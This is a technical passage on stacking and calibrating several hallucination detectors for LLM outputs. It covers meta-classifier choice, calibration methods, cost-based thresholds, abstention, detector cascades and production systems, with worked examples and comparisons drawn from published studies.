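Scores are often missing. A judge may time out or refuse to answer, and some commercial interfaces don't return token probabilities. One solution is to fill the gap with a constant and add an input that is 1 when the score is missing and 0 otherwise. In an ordinary logistic regression, the choice of constant then makes no difference, because the weight on the added input adjusts for it. Some boosted-tree programs, including XGBoost, handle gaps by learning which branch to use when a value is missing. Either method works only if scores are missing for the same reasons in training and in use.

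A score can also be present but carry little information, as with semantic entropy when all the sampled answers agree. The stacked classifier in *From Tokens to Semantics* therefore takes the number of clusters as a separate input.

Other inputs can describe the text itself. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* gives its meta-classifier the sentence's position, the document's length and three measures of how many words are new. In a logistic regression, an input like length only raises or lowers the final log-odds. To make the NLI score count for less in long documents, the developer has to add the product of the NLI score and length as another input. Text features can also reflect coincidences in the dataset. For example, if a model that often hallucinates wrote most of the long answers in the training data, the meta-classifier may learn to treat length as a sign of hallucination.

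### A worked combination

Suppose that four detectors have scored an answer and that the meta-classifier has an intercept of −0.5. The weights are invented.

| Detector | Score | Log-odds | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLI model | 0.70 | 0.847 | 0.6 | 0.508 |
| Embedding similarity, converted to a probability | 0.30 | −0.847 | 0.1 | −0.085 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.80 | 1.386 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
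| LLM judge | 0.90 | 2.197 | 0.8 | 1.758 |

The contributions add up to 2.874. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 2.374, and σ(2.374) = 0.915, so the answer has an estimated 91.5% chance of being a hallucination.

The plain average of the four scores is 0.675. It gives the embedding score as much weight as the judge's and can't exceed the highest score. The meta-classifier's probability is above all four scores because three detectors agree and each adds some evidence. If the detectors were independent and half of all texts were hallucinations, all the weights would be 1, the intercept would be 0, and the probability would be 0.973. The weights in the table are smaller to account for overlap between the detectors.

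Log-odds make differences near certainty count for more. If the judge's score rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the final probability rises from 0.915 to 0.987, while the plain average rises by only 0.02. This is useful if the judge's 0.99 indicates stronger evidence. But many judges output probabilities near 1 even when they are wrong, so it may be better to convert their scores with a one-input logistic regression first, as with the cosine.

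### Why the weights are poor explanations

Each weight in the table measures what a detector adds once the others are in the model, so a fairly good detector that overlaps with them can have a weight near zero. The weights therefore don't rank the detectors by individual usefulness, and the judge's weight being eight times the embedding score's doesn't mean the judge is eight times as useful.

The weights of correlated detectors are also unstable. If the classifier and the judge nearly always gave the same log-odds, weights of 0.5 and 0.8 would produce almost the same probabilities as weights of 1.2 and 0.1. Both pairs would then fit the training data about equally well, and a new sample could easily change which detector gets the larger weight. With two inputs, a correlation of ρ multiplies the standard error of each weight by about 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 when ρ = 0.9.

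Ting and Witten combined a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on simulated digit displays, using linear regression as the meta-classifier. For one of the ten digits, the weights were −0.42, 0.47 and 0.56 respectively, so the decision tree counted against that digit. When they refitted the model without allowing negative weights, they got 0, 0.37 and 0.43, which removed the tree's influence for that digit. The overall error rate was almost identical, at 31.4% before the change and 31.3% after. The constraint made little difference to accuracy on any of their ten datasets, but they recommended it because it makes the weights easier to interpret.

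A more reliable way to measure a detector's value is to remove it, refit the meta-classifier and compare the results on held-out data. Two near-duplicate detectors will each seem dispensable in this test, so it helps to also try removing both.

### Choosing a meta-classifier

Meta-classifiers differ mainly in how complicated a rule they can learn. A random forest trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. With four detectors, a logistic regression learns five numbers, whereas 100 boosted trees with three levels of splits have up to 800 output values. The label counts in this table are rough guides because the number needed also depends on how many inputs there are and how rare hallucinations are.

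| Meta-classifier | What it can learn | Labels needed | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed average | Nothing | None, except to choose a cut-off | Gives a poor detector as much influence as a good one |
| Logistic regression | One weight per input and an intercept | A few hundred | Learns conditional rules only if a developer adds them as inputs |
| Random forest | Conditional rules and uneven effects of a score | Probably a thousand or more | Treats nearby scores alike when they fall in the same branches |
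| Boosted trees | The same kinds of rule, in finer detail | Usually thousands | Overfits easily without careful settings |

The evidence for starting with a linear model is old but fairly consistent. Ting and Witten compared four meta-classifiers on ten datasets, none of them about hallucinations. When the inputs were probabilities, linear regression beat the best base model on nine datasets and tied on the tenth. A decision tree did worse than the best base model on seven, though it was a single tree, not a forest. On seven datasets, linear regression also did better with the base models' probabilities than with their yes-or-no verdicts, and on one it did worse. This agrees with the argument for passing on a detector's score instead of its verdict.

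Newer work on hallucinations also gives some support for simple models. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, logistic regression had the best F1 for combining two detectors of speech-recognition errors, and neither a decision tree nor a random forest improved on it. *HALT-RAG* (2025), which builds its features from two frozen NLI models and word overlap, uses simple meta-classifiers but chooses a different one for each task.

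Trees are more attractive when a detector's reliability depends on the text. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a paper on accounting standards, uses boosted trees to combine the probabilities from three LLMs with an embedding of the text. According to the paper, which LLM to trust depends on the content, not on how confident the LLMs are. A logistic regression with the same inputs could not learn this because it would give each LLM a fixed weight. The system had 8,837 human-labelled items, far more than most teams checking their own documents have. Its text encoder was trained without labels, so the embeddings could not leak any.

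A fixed average is reasonable when the detectors are about equally good. On the datasets where Ting and Witten's base models had similar error rates, a majority vote did about as well as stacking. When one model was much better than the others, the vote did badly. On a vowel-recognition dataset, the vote's error rate was 13.0%, against 2.6% for the best single model and 2.5% for stacking. An NLI model, an embedding score and an LLM judge will often differ widely in quality, so learning the weights should matter more for them than for a panel of similar judges.

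The share of hallucinations in the training data can also distort the meta-classifier's scores. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* uses logistic regression with balanced class weights, which give the rarer class more influence during training. If 20% of texts are hallucinations, each hallucinated text counts four times as much as a supported one. This raises the intercept by about log 4, or 1.39, so a text with a true hallucination probability of 0.2 gets a score of about 0.5. The ranking of the texts barely changes, but the score no longer estimates the probability of hallucination.

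### Training with 250 labels

TabPFN is an alternative for small datasets. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, trained on large numbers of artificial tables (McCarter, *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, 2025). The user supplies the labelled examples as context, much like the examples in an LLM prompt, and the network's own weights stay fixed. TabPFN can learn more complicated rules than logistic regression without fitting hundreds of new values. But it needs the labelled examples for every prediction, and it produces no per-detector weights for a developer to inspect.

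Belikova, Polev and colleagues (2025), in *Data-efficient Meta-models for Evaluation of Context-based Questions and Answers in LLMs*, tested TabPFN on three sets of questions with source documents. Their inputs were summaries of an LLM's hidden states and attention weights, reduced to at most 500 features, rather than scores from different detectors. Attention weights indicate how much the model draws on each earlier token.

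| Classifier | EManual | ExpertQA | RAGTruth | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN | 0.716 | 0.820 | 0.814 | 0.783 |
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.822 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.683 | 0.793 | 0.818 | 0.765 |

TabPFN had the best average, but it came first only on EManual, a set of questions about product manuals. Logistic regression was slightly ahead on ExpertQA, and CatBoost was slightly ahead on RAGTruth. The differences are so small that the results are weak evidence for preferring TabPFN, but they show that logistic regression can be competitive even with many inputs.

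Belikova and colleagues conclude that 250 labelled examples are enough to compete with strong GPT-4o judges, but their results across training sizes are less encouraging.

| Labelled examples | EManual | ExpertQA | RAGTruth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.525 | 0.694 | 0.660 |
| 250 | 0.590 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| 500 | 0.605 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| 1,000 | 0.643 | 0.799 | – |

With 250 examples, these AUROCs are above those of a simple GPT-4o judge on ExpertQA (0.742) and RAGTruth (0.700), but below the judge's on EManual (0.623). They are well below those of RAGAS, a more elaborate evaluation system that also used GPT-4o and scored between 0.816 and 0.839. The 250-example figures seem to be averages over several methods, so TabPFN alone may have done better. The AUROC on EManual rose by 0.05 between 250 and 1,000 examples, so it had not plateaued at 250.

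The researchers held out a fifth of the 250 examples for validation. GPT-4 produced the labels for EManual and ExpertQA, so the classifiers were partly learning to reproduce its judgements. A meta-classifier that takes only four detector scores has far fewer inputs and might need fewer labels, but the researchers did not test one in this experiment.

### Selecting detectors

A developer with many candidate detectors also has to decide which ones to include. In *EnsemHalDet*, Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) studied hallucinations by models that answer questions about images. They trained a separate logistic regression on the output of each attention head, one of the many small units within a transformer layer, and on the hidden state of each layer. For Llama 3.2 11B, this gave them 1,280 attention detectors and 40 hidden-state detectors to choose from.

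They divided the validation data into two halves. On the first half, they ranked the detectors by AUROC and kept the best 30 attention detectors and the best 10 hidden-state detectors. On the second half, they built the ensemble one detector at a time, always adding the one that raised its AUROC the most. They stopped when no detector improved the AUROC or the ensemble had ten, then combined the chosen detectors with a logistic regression. The second stage accounts for overlap between detectors, since a near-copy of one already in the ensemble would add little.

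Using separate halves is important because the top-scoring detector among many is usually partly lucky. On the larger of the two datasets, each half had about 194 answers, of which only about 40 were correct. If a detector's true AUROC is 0.80, its measured AUROC on a sample of this size has a standard error of about 0.03. Among 1,280 such detectors with independent errors, the best would appear to have an AUROC of about 0.90. Related detectors have correlated errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but the top detector's score on the first half still wouldn't be a fair estimate of its quality. Once the developer has used the second half to choose an ensemble, that half can't give a fair estimate of the ensemble's quality either, and only the test set can.

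Miyazato and colleagues don't state which data they used to fit the meta-classifier. The training set would be a poor choice because the detectors were trained on it. The second half of the validation set would be better, though it would then be used for both selection and weighting.

Their results hardly support their conclusion that learning how to combine the detectors works better than averaging them. In 18 comparisons across models, datasets and types of detector, the AUROCs of the stack and the plain average never differed by more than 0.005, while the standard deviations across five runs were between 0.012 and 0.038. Selection had already removed the weak detectors, and those that remained were of similar kinds, so equal weights were probably close to the best ones.

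### The Super Learner guarantee

Stacking also has a mathematical guarantee. van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, proved that, with enough data, weights chosen from out-of-fold predictions do nearly as well as the best weights available. Here a model's error is the average squared difference between its predicted probability and the true one. For n examples, V folds and any positive number δ, the theorem states that

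expected error of the chosen weights ≤ (1 + δ) × expected error of the best weights + C(δ) × V × log(n)/n,

where C(δ) is a constant that depends on δ. The "best weights" are those that someone who knew the true probabilities would choose from the same set of options. The number of options can grow with the data, but not too quickly, and the outcomes and predictions have to be bounded, as probabilities are.

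Van der Laan and colleagues suggest logistic regression as one method for combining the predictions. If its inputs are the detectors' log-odds, a weight of 1 on one detector, 0 on the others and no intercept returns that detector's own probability, because σ reverses the log-odds. The combination can therefore reproduce any single detector, so the best weights cannot have a larger error than the best detector. Logistic regression on the raw probabilities lacks this property because it cannot return a detector's probabilities unchanged.

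The guarantee is weak for small datasets. With five folds, V × log(n)/n is 0.11 for 250 examples and 0.005 for 10,000, before multiplying by the unknown constant. For comparison, if 20% of texts are hallucinations, giving every text a probability of 0.2 has an error of at most 0.16.

The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent, but several summaries of the same article are not. Ten summaries of each of 100 articles may therefore be much less informative than 1,000 unrelated examples. The best weights are those that work best on texts like the training data, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a new type of document or a new model whose errors look different.

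## From combined score to decision: calibration, thresholds and cost

An application uses a meta-classifier's score to decide whether to show the text, block it or send it to a person. The best choice depends on how likely a hallucination really is and how serious each kind of mistake is. The detectors also take time and money to run, so it may be better not to run all of them on every text.

### HALT-RAG from text to score

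*HALT-RAG* covers every step from the text to the decision. The system splits the source and the generated text into non-overlapping windows of 320 tokens, and pairs source windows (premises) with generated ones (hypotheses). Two frozen NLI models score each pair, and the system keeps the maximum and mean of each NLI probability over all pairs. It adds the lengths of the two texts, their ratio and two measures of word overlap: ROUGE-L, which is based on words that occur in the same order in both texts, and Jaccard similarity, the share of distinct words that the texts have in common.

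For example, a 1,500-token source and a 100-token summary make five pairs, each consisting of one source window and the whole summary. If one window supports the summary with an entailment probability of 0.9 and the other four give 0.05 each, the maximum is 0.9 and the mean is 0.22. As with sentence pairs, every value can be low when the evidence is spread across several windows, so these windows suit short answers better than summaries.

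A linear meta-classifier, trained out of fold, combines these features into one score. For question answering, the classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), whose score is a distance from the boundary between the two classes and can be any number. A calibrator converts the score into a probability, which a threshold turns into a decision. These are the results on HaluEval, whose artificial errors may be easier to detect than natural ones.

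| Task | Meta-classifier | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | Logistic regression | 0.377 | 0.712 | 0.851 | 0.776 | 0.011 |
| Question answering | Linear SVM | 0.395 | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.979 | 0.005 |
| Dialogue | Logistic regression | 0.421 | 0.706 | 0.776 | 0.739 | 0.013 |

The system combines two NLI models with simple text features. It has no embedding score, fine-tuned classifier or LLM judge, so it is only a partial test of combining different kinds of detector. On a development set of summaries, the full system had an F1 of 0.768. Removing the length and overlap features lowered F1 to 0.755, and removing one NLI model (RoBERTa) lowered it to 0.750. Removing the entailment probabilities lowered it most, to 0.723.

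The paper does not report results for RoBERTa on its own. RoBERTa may do as well alone as the two models do together, in which case the drop to 0.750 would only show that RoBERTa is the better model.

The other NLI model is also in doubt, because the paper names it as microsoft/deberta-v3-large, which Microsoft describes as a general pre-trained model. NLI versions, such as Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3-large fine-tuned on MNLI*, are separate models with further training. If the developers loaded the general model, its output layer would have started with random weights, and its "entailment probabilities" would mean very little. They may have run an NLI version and shortened its name in the paper. The F1 of 0.750 with DeBERTa alone doesn't settle which model they used, because the length and overlap features could explain why it is well above the 0.667 that flagging every text would give on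 balanced data.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A calibrator is a function from raw scores to probabilities. A developer fits it on labelled examples that did not train the meta-classifier.

Platt scaling applies the same kind of one-input logistic regression used to convert cosine similarity, σ(a + b × s), to the meta-classifier's score s. With a = −0.2 and b = 2, an SVM output of 1 becomes 0.86 and an output of −1 becomes 0.10. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that this S-shaped curve suits SVMs and boosted trees, because their scores tend to be distorted in an S shape. Temperature scaling is simpler and only divides the log-odds by a number T. With T = 2, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75.

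Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of hallucination never falls as the score rises. It sorts the examples by score and starts with their labels, 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a supported text. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall. The labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the order of the scores, but it overfits easily, and in this example it produces a probability of exactly 1 from only three hallucinations.

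Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compare these two methods with several newer ones. Beta calibration is for scores between 0 and 1 and has three parameters:

p = σ(c + a × ln s − b × ln(1 − s)).

If a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling applied to the log-odds. If they differ, the curve can correct high and low scores by different amounts. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the curve leaves the scores unchanged, which ordinary Platt scaling cannot do.

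Venn–Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice for each new text, once with the text added as a supported example and once as a hallucination. This gives two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, and a wide gap between them indicates few similar examples. The formula p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁) merges them into one, so 0.60 and 0.70 become 0.64.

Manokhin and Grønhaug tested the calibration methods on 21 classifiers and a range of tabular datasets, none of them about hallucinations. Venn–Abers reduced the log loss (the loss that logistic regression minimises) by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Isotonic regression increased it slightly, probably because the method can output probabilities of 0 or 1, which incur a huge loss when wrong. Platt scaling helped in only half of the cases. Some strong classifiers, such as CatBoost, usually did better without calibration, partly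 because calibration uses labelled examples that the classifier could have trained on.

A plain logistic regression on a few detector scores may not need a calibrator, because it already outputs probabilities. A calibrator is more useful after an SVM, or after training with balanced class weights, which inflate the predicted probability of the rarer class.

Calibrating on a small set can make probabilities less accurate. *JEV-as-a-Judge* fitted a separate temperature for each of three benchmarks. On new examples, log loss fell from 0.496 to 0.304 on HaluEval but rose on the other two, where the task is to pick the better of two responses. The calibration sets for those two had only 64 and 32 pairs.

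Combining detectors can itself improve calibration. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) took a weighted average of two scores, one from LettuceDetect, a token-level classifier, and one from a logistic regression on the hidden states of a separate LLM that reads the source and the answer. On RAGTruth, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.101 for LettuceDetect, 0.073 for the logistic regression and 0.037 for the weighted average. The two scores erred in different directions, so some of their errors cancelled out.

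The low ECEs in *HALT-RAG* are less convincing because the paper fits its final calibrator on the out-of-fold predictions and apparently computes its results on the same ones. Isotonic regression sets each step of its curve to the observed share of hallucinations in that step, so its ECE on its own training examples should be exactly zero. The two tasks that use it have reported ECEs of 0.011 and 0.013, so the code may have held out some data or calculated ECE differently. Even so, these figures are not a clean estimate of calibration error on new texts.

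### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose that a text has a probability p of being a hallucination, that a false alarm costs c_FP, and that a missed hallucination costs c_FN. Flagging the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, since it is a mistake only if the text is supported. Passing it has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN, which rearranges to

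p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives the opposite case, in which a false alarm costs four times as much and the threshold is 0.8. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that the costs can also vary from text to text. A medical assistant could use a lower threshold for sentences about doses than for sentences about opening hours.

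The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold cannot guarantee error rates when the classifier is overconfident. An alternative is to try every threshold on a labelled validation set and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This works without calibration if the set contains enough labelled hallucinations to estimate the costs.

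*HALT-RAG* uses a different rule. It picks the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a precision of at least 0.70. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × caught hallucinations / (flagged texts + all hallucinations).

Flagging one more text that has probability p of being a hallucination adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1, so the best threshold for calibrated probabilities is half the best F1. For summaries that would be 0.388, close to the 0.377 that the system uses. For dialogue, half the reported F1 is 0.370, and the actual threshold of 0.421 is probably higher because of the precision rule.

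Maximising F1 therefore amounts to choosing a cost ratio without considering the harm from each kind of error. A threshold of 0.377 is right if a miss is about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which may not be true in the application. Each threshold also seems to have been chosen on the same predictions used to score it. Precision for dialogue is 0.706, so it could easily fall below the 0.70 minimum on a new sample.

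The threshold also has to change whenever the combination changes. When Rathmayr and colleagues lowered LettuceDetect's weight from 0.50 to 0.45, AUROC rose by only 0.0004, but F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 rose from 0.804 to 0.820 because all the scores had shifted slightly.

### When hallucinations are rare

HaluEval has about as many hallucinations as supported texts. For summaries, a precision of 0.712 and a recall of 0.851 on balanced data imply a false positive rate of

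0.851 × (1 − 0.712) / 0.712 = 0.34.

Now suppose only 5% of summaries are hallucinated. Out of 1,000 summaries, the system catches about 43 of the 50 hallucinated ones and also flags about 327 of the 950 supported ones. Precision is then 43 / 370, or about 12%, although recall and the false positive rate have not changed.

| Task | False positive rate | Precision at 50% hallucinations | At 20% | At 5% |
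| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 34% | 71% | 38% | 12% |
| Question answering | 1.6% | 98% | 94% | 76% |
| Dialogue | 32% | 71% | 38% | 11% |

Rates this low are realistic. On RAGTruth, 9.3% of GPT-4's responses contain unsupported content. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports hallucinations in 34 (6.8%) of an early sample of 500 outputs from production and benchmark systems at Microsoft.

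If only the share of hallucinations changes, from π to π′, the probabilities are easy to correct:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)],

where the odds are p / (1 − p). Going from 50% to 5% divides the odds by 19. The summary threshold of 0.377 then corresponds to a true probability of only 0.031, so flagging at that level makes sense only if a miss costs about 31 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs four times as much, the correct threshold of 0.2 corresponds to 0.83 on the system's original scale.

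The correction assumes that only the rate of hallucinations has changed. If a better model wrote the texts, the hallucinated and supported texts themselves probably look different too. Rathmayr and colleagues' results show both effects. At a threshold of 0.5, their averaged score had an F1 of 0.82 over all six generators in RAGTruth, but between 0.56 and 0.58 on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which are hallucinated. Much of that drop comes from the lower rate of hallucinations, but AUROC also fell, from 0.924 to 0.872 and 0.858, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

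### Abstaining

A system can also decline to decide and send the text to a person. If a review costs c_R and the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when it costs less than either automatic decision. The system should

- pass the text if p < c_R / c_FN;
- flag it if p > 1 − c_R / c_FP;
- ask for a review in between.

With c_FP = 1, c_FN = 4 and c_R = 0.3, the system should pass texts whose probability of hallucination is below 0.075, flag those above 0.70 and send the rest to a reviewer. Raising c_R narrows the range sent to review, which disappears once c_R reaches 0.8. Reviewers also make mistakes, which makes review less valuable.

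*HALT-RAG* instead fixes the share of texts that it sets aside, at about 10%.

| Task | Texts decided | Precision before and after | F1 before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 89.4% | 0.712 → 0.798 | 0.776 → 0.782 |
| Question answering | 90.6% | 0.984 → 0.998 | 0.979 → 0.980 |
| Dialogue | 90.2% | 0.706 → 0.783 | 0.739 → 0.724 |

Precision rose on all three tasks, but the figures for dialogue imply that recall on the remaining texts fell from 0.776 to 0.673. Setting aside a tenth of the texts cannot explain such a large drop, because recall on the rest would still be 0.72 even if every text set aside were a hallucination that the system had caught. With the stricter threshold, the system must therefore also have missed some hallucinations that it used to flag. Part of the gain in precision comes from this higher threshold, which the system could use without abstaining.

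### What the detectors cost

The meta-classifier takes very little compute to run. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) cautions that a small logistic classifier does not make the whole system efficient, because the system also requires extra generations and feature extraction, and causes delays and false alarms. Li and colleagues therefore separate the resources needed to gather a detector's evidence from those needed to fit the detector and compute its score. A semantic entropy score is quick to calculate once the answers have been sampled, but generating those answers takes a lot of compute.

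With ten samples per prompt, a consistency score needs ten extra generations. The non-contradiction score then takes ten NLI calls, and semantic entropy takes up to 90, when it compares all 45 pairs of samples in both directions. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that sampling methods need five to ten times as much compute as a single answer and take seconds per query. Several consistency scores can share the same samples, so adding a second one takes little extra compute.

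The table gives measured times for checking a text against a source. Rathmayr and colleagues timed the first two detectors on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. The times for the three judges come from Liu and colleagues and include the delay of each company's interface, so the comparison is rough.

| Detector | Average time per text | Fee per 1,000 texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LettuceDetect (396 million parameters) | 0.08 s | None, but needs a server |
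| Logistic regression on an LLM's hidden states | 0.06–0.20 s | None, but needs a server |
| Jev | 0.28 s | $0.08 |
| Perplexity Decider | 0.34 s | $0.03 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.0 s | $4.10 |

GPT-6 Astra cost about $12 per 1,000 judgements in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, which used a mix of tasks.

Running detectors in parallel saves time but not computation. In theory, the delay is set by the slowest detector, but when Rathmayr and colleagues ran two detectors at once on separate cards in one machine, the total time was 33% longer than the slower one alone should have taken.

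### Running cheap detectors first

A cascade runs a cheap detector on every text and calls a more expensive one only when the first is uncertain. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives its expected cost as

c₁ + β₁c₂ + β₁β₂c₃ + …,

where cᵢ is the cost of detector i and βᵢ is the share of texts that it passes on. This is never more than the cost of running every detector. If Decider checks 1,000 texts for $0.03 and sends 20% of them to GPT-6 Sol, the total is about $0.85 instead of $4.13. Uncertain texts may be longer than average, so the saving can be smaller. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, sending 17% of HaluEval answers to GPT-6 Astra cost 20% of what it would have cost to send them all. The combination kept 99.8% of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy.

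The rule for human review can also be used to decide when a second detector is worth its fee. Suppose that a false alarm costs $0.10, a miss costs $0.40 and a call to GPT-6 Sol as a judge costs $0.004. If the judge were always right, the call would be worth making for any text with a probability of hallucination between 0.01 and 0.96. The judge's mistakes narrow this range, but at these prices the delay is usually a better reason to skip the call than the fee.

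Liu and colleagues built cascades using only decision models. The best one for RAGTruth started with Decider and reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 82.7% for either Decider or GPT-6 Sol alone, at 1% to 3% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. They chose the share of texts to pass on using the same data they used to measure accuracy, but cross-validation lowered the result by at most half a point. For contradictions within a text, the best cascade passed nothing on, because the other models did not help with Decider's uncertain cases.

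A cascade can fail if the first detector is confident but wrong, because the text then never reaches the second. It can also fail if the second detector is little more accurate than the first. *JEV-as-a-Judge* includes 200 general responses with no source to check them against. Jev agreed with the human labels on only 53.5% of these, yet its average confidence was 0.91 and was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. GPT-5.4 agreed with 56.0% of the labels, so passing more of the responses on to it would hardly have helped.

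The confidence level at which the first detector decides alone is also easy to set wrongly from a small sample. *JEV-as-a-Judge* allows the cascade to be at most two percentage points less accurate than the stronger judge. With about 100 labelled examples, the cheapest level that seems to meet this limit fails to meet it on new data about 45% of the time. Requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to meet the limit reduces that risk to about 5%, but requires more calls to the stronger judge.

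Mixing scores from two stages can also cause problems. Rathmayr and colleagues sent only uncertain texts to their second detector and replaced the first score with the second. This raised AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 over LettuceDetect alone but lowered the best F1 by 0.026 to 0.042. Most texts settled at the first stage had scores near zero, while those sent to the second had scores spread over the middle of the range, and no single threshold suited both groups. Calibrating each stage separately, so that a score of 0.3 means the same at both, might help, but the researchers did not test this. With stacking, this would mean fitting one meta-classifier on the first-stage scores and another on the full set of scores, with the second fitted on the kind of text that reaches the second stage.

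Some systems choose a detector before computing any score. *HalluScan* uses features such as response length and question complexity to send 40% of queries to an NLI model and 60% to sampling methods. Compared with using semantic entropy for every query, this cut average computation by a factor of about 1.7, but AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.634. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) proposes a first check that needs even less computation. It compares tokens with a reference table on a CPU and passes doubtful cases on to NLI, retrieval or sampling. The check is about 100,000 times faster than the slower methods, with an AUROC 0.15 lower, although the slower methods' times were estimated, not measured. It is weak at detecting reasoning errors.

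### Two production systems

Microsoft was running a combined detector in its products by 2024. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the service used three models:

- an entity model that looked for names and dates missing from the source;
- an NLI model;
- a token-level classifier that marked unsupported spans.

The developers trained boosted trees to combine the detectors' scores, using about 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. They left LLM judges out of the service because of their cost and speed. The service took 1.2 seconds at the median and 2.0 seconds for the slowest 5% of requests, compared with 7.9 seconds for a GPT-4 judge.

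The service flagged about 3% of outputs. In a separate test on 630 bullet points from summaries, it flagged 25, and a human checker agreed with 15, a precision of 60% (95% confidence interval about 39% to 79%). On live traffic, GPT-4 agreed with more than 80% of the flags, but GPT-4 had also labelled the training data, so the human figure is the better guide. Neither test measured how many hallucinations the service missed. The paper's comparison of detectors includes the three models and GPT-4 but not the combination, so it doesn't show what the boosted trees added.

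A later version of the service sent flagged outputs to GPT-4 for rewriting, which reduced the share of outputs it had to block from 3.2% to 0.58%. Rewriting added 4.7 seconds, but so few outputs needed it that the median and 95th-percentile latency stayed the same.

HaluGate is much faster. vLLM, an open-source project for running LLMs, introduced it in December 2025 (vLLM, 2025). A small classifier first decides whether the prompt calls for facts, so that requests for poems and opinions skip the check. If the prompt does call for facts and the system has retrieved data to check against, a token-level classifier marks unsupported spans and an NLI model compares each span with the data. HaluGate combines their outputs with a fixed rule instead of stacking, dropping the alarm if the NLI model finds that the data entail the span. The NLI model can therefore remove false alarms but cannot recover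 a hallucination that the token-level classifier missed.

The median delay is 76 milliseconds: 12 for the prompt classifier, 1 for extracting the data, 45 for the token-level classifier and 18 for the NLI model. The 99th percentiles of the same steps add up to 162 milliseconds. These times apply to short sources, since the token-level classifier alone takes about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens and 365 for 16,000.

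vLLM also reports an efficiency gain of 72.2% from skipping prompts that need no check. Only about 35% of its queries are of that kind, so skipping them should save about a third of the detection work at most. The token-level classifier has an F1 of 59% on its own, and vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the whole pipeline.

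## How much stacking has gained over the best single detector

The fair baseline for a meta-classifier is the single detector that does best on validation data, because anyone with the labelled examples needed for stacking could use them to pick that detector instead. A meta-classifier usually beats the average of its inputs, but that is easier than beating the best one. If three detectors have AUROCs of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and a stack of all three reaches 0.81, it gains 0.11 over the average detector but only 0.01 over the best.

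Papers define the best single detector in different ways. Some compare a combination with the detector that has the highest average over all datasets, and others with the best detector for each dataset. The second baseline is harder to beat because the best detector often changes between datasets. Some papers also pick the best detector using the test results, which makes it look slightly better than it would on new texts and understates the gain from combining. Picking the best of several combinations using the test results overstates the gain.

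### Early results on grounded text

The largest gain in the early work comes from *TRUE*, which averaged three scores with equal weights and so had no weights to overfit. Two are NLI scores, one from the 11-billion-parameter model that reads each source whole and the other from the max-then-mean version of SummaC. The third, Q², checks a text by generating questions about it. Given "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899", it might pick out "1899", generate the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" and look for the answer in the source. An NLI model then compares that answer with "1899". A text's score is the average over its questions.

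| Scores averaged | Mean AUROC over nine datasets |
| --- | --- |
| Large NLI model alone | 0.815 |
| SummaC alone | 0.814 |
| Q² alone | 0.807 |
| Large NLI model and SummaC | 0.838 |
| Large NLI model and Q² | 0.847 |
| SummaC and Q² | 0.849 |
| All three | 0.860 |

Averaging the two NLI scores raised AUROC by 0.023, although the two detectors serve much the same function. Pairing either of them with Q² raised it more. Under the normal model for two detectors, these gains correspond to a correlation of about 0.65 between the two NLI scores and a little under 0.5 between Q² and either of them. The estimates are rough because the AUROCs are averages over very different datasets, but they fit the expectation that detectors of different kinds are less correlated.

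The full gain of 0.045 is over a single detector used on every dataset. The average gained only 0.020 over the best of the three detectors on each dataset. It beat all three on DialFact, a set of dialogue replies (0.904 against 0.861 for the best of them), but did slightly worse than the large NLI model on MNBM, a set of news summaries (0.766 against 0.779). More than half of the total gain therefore came from not having to rely on one detector where it was weak.

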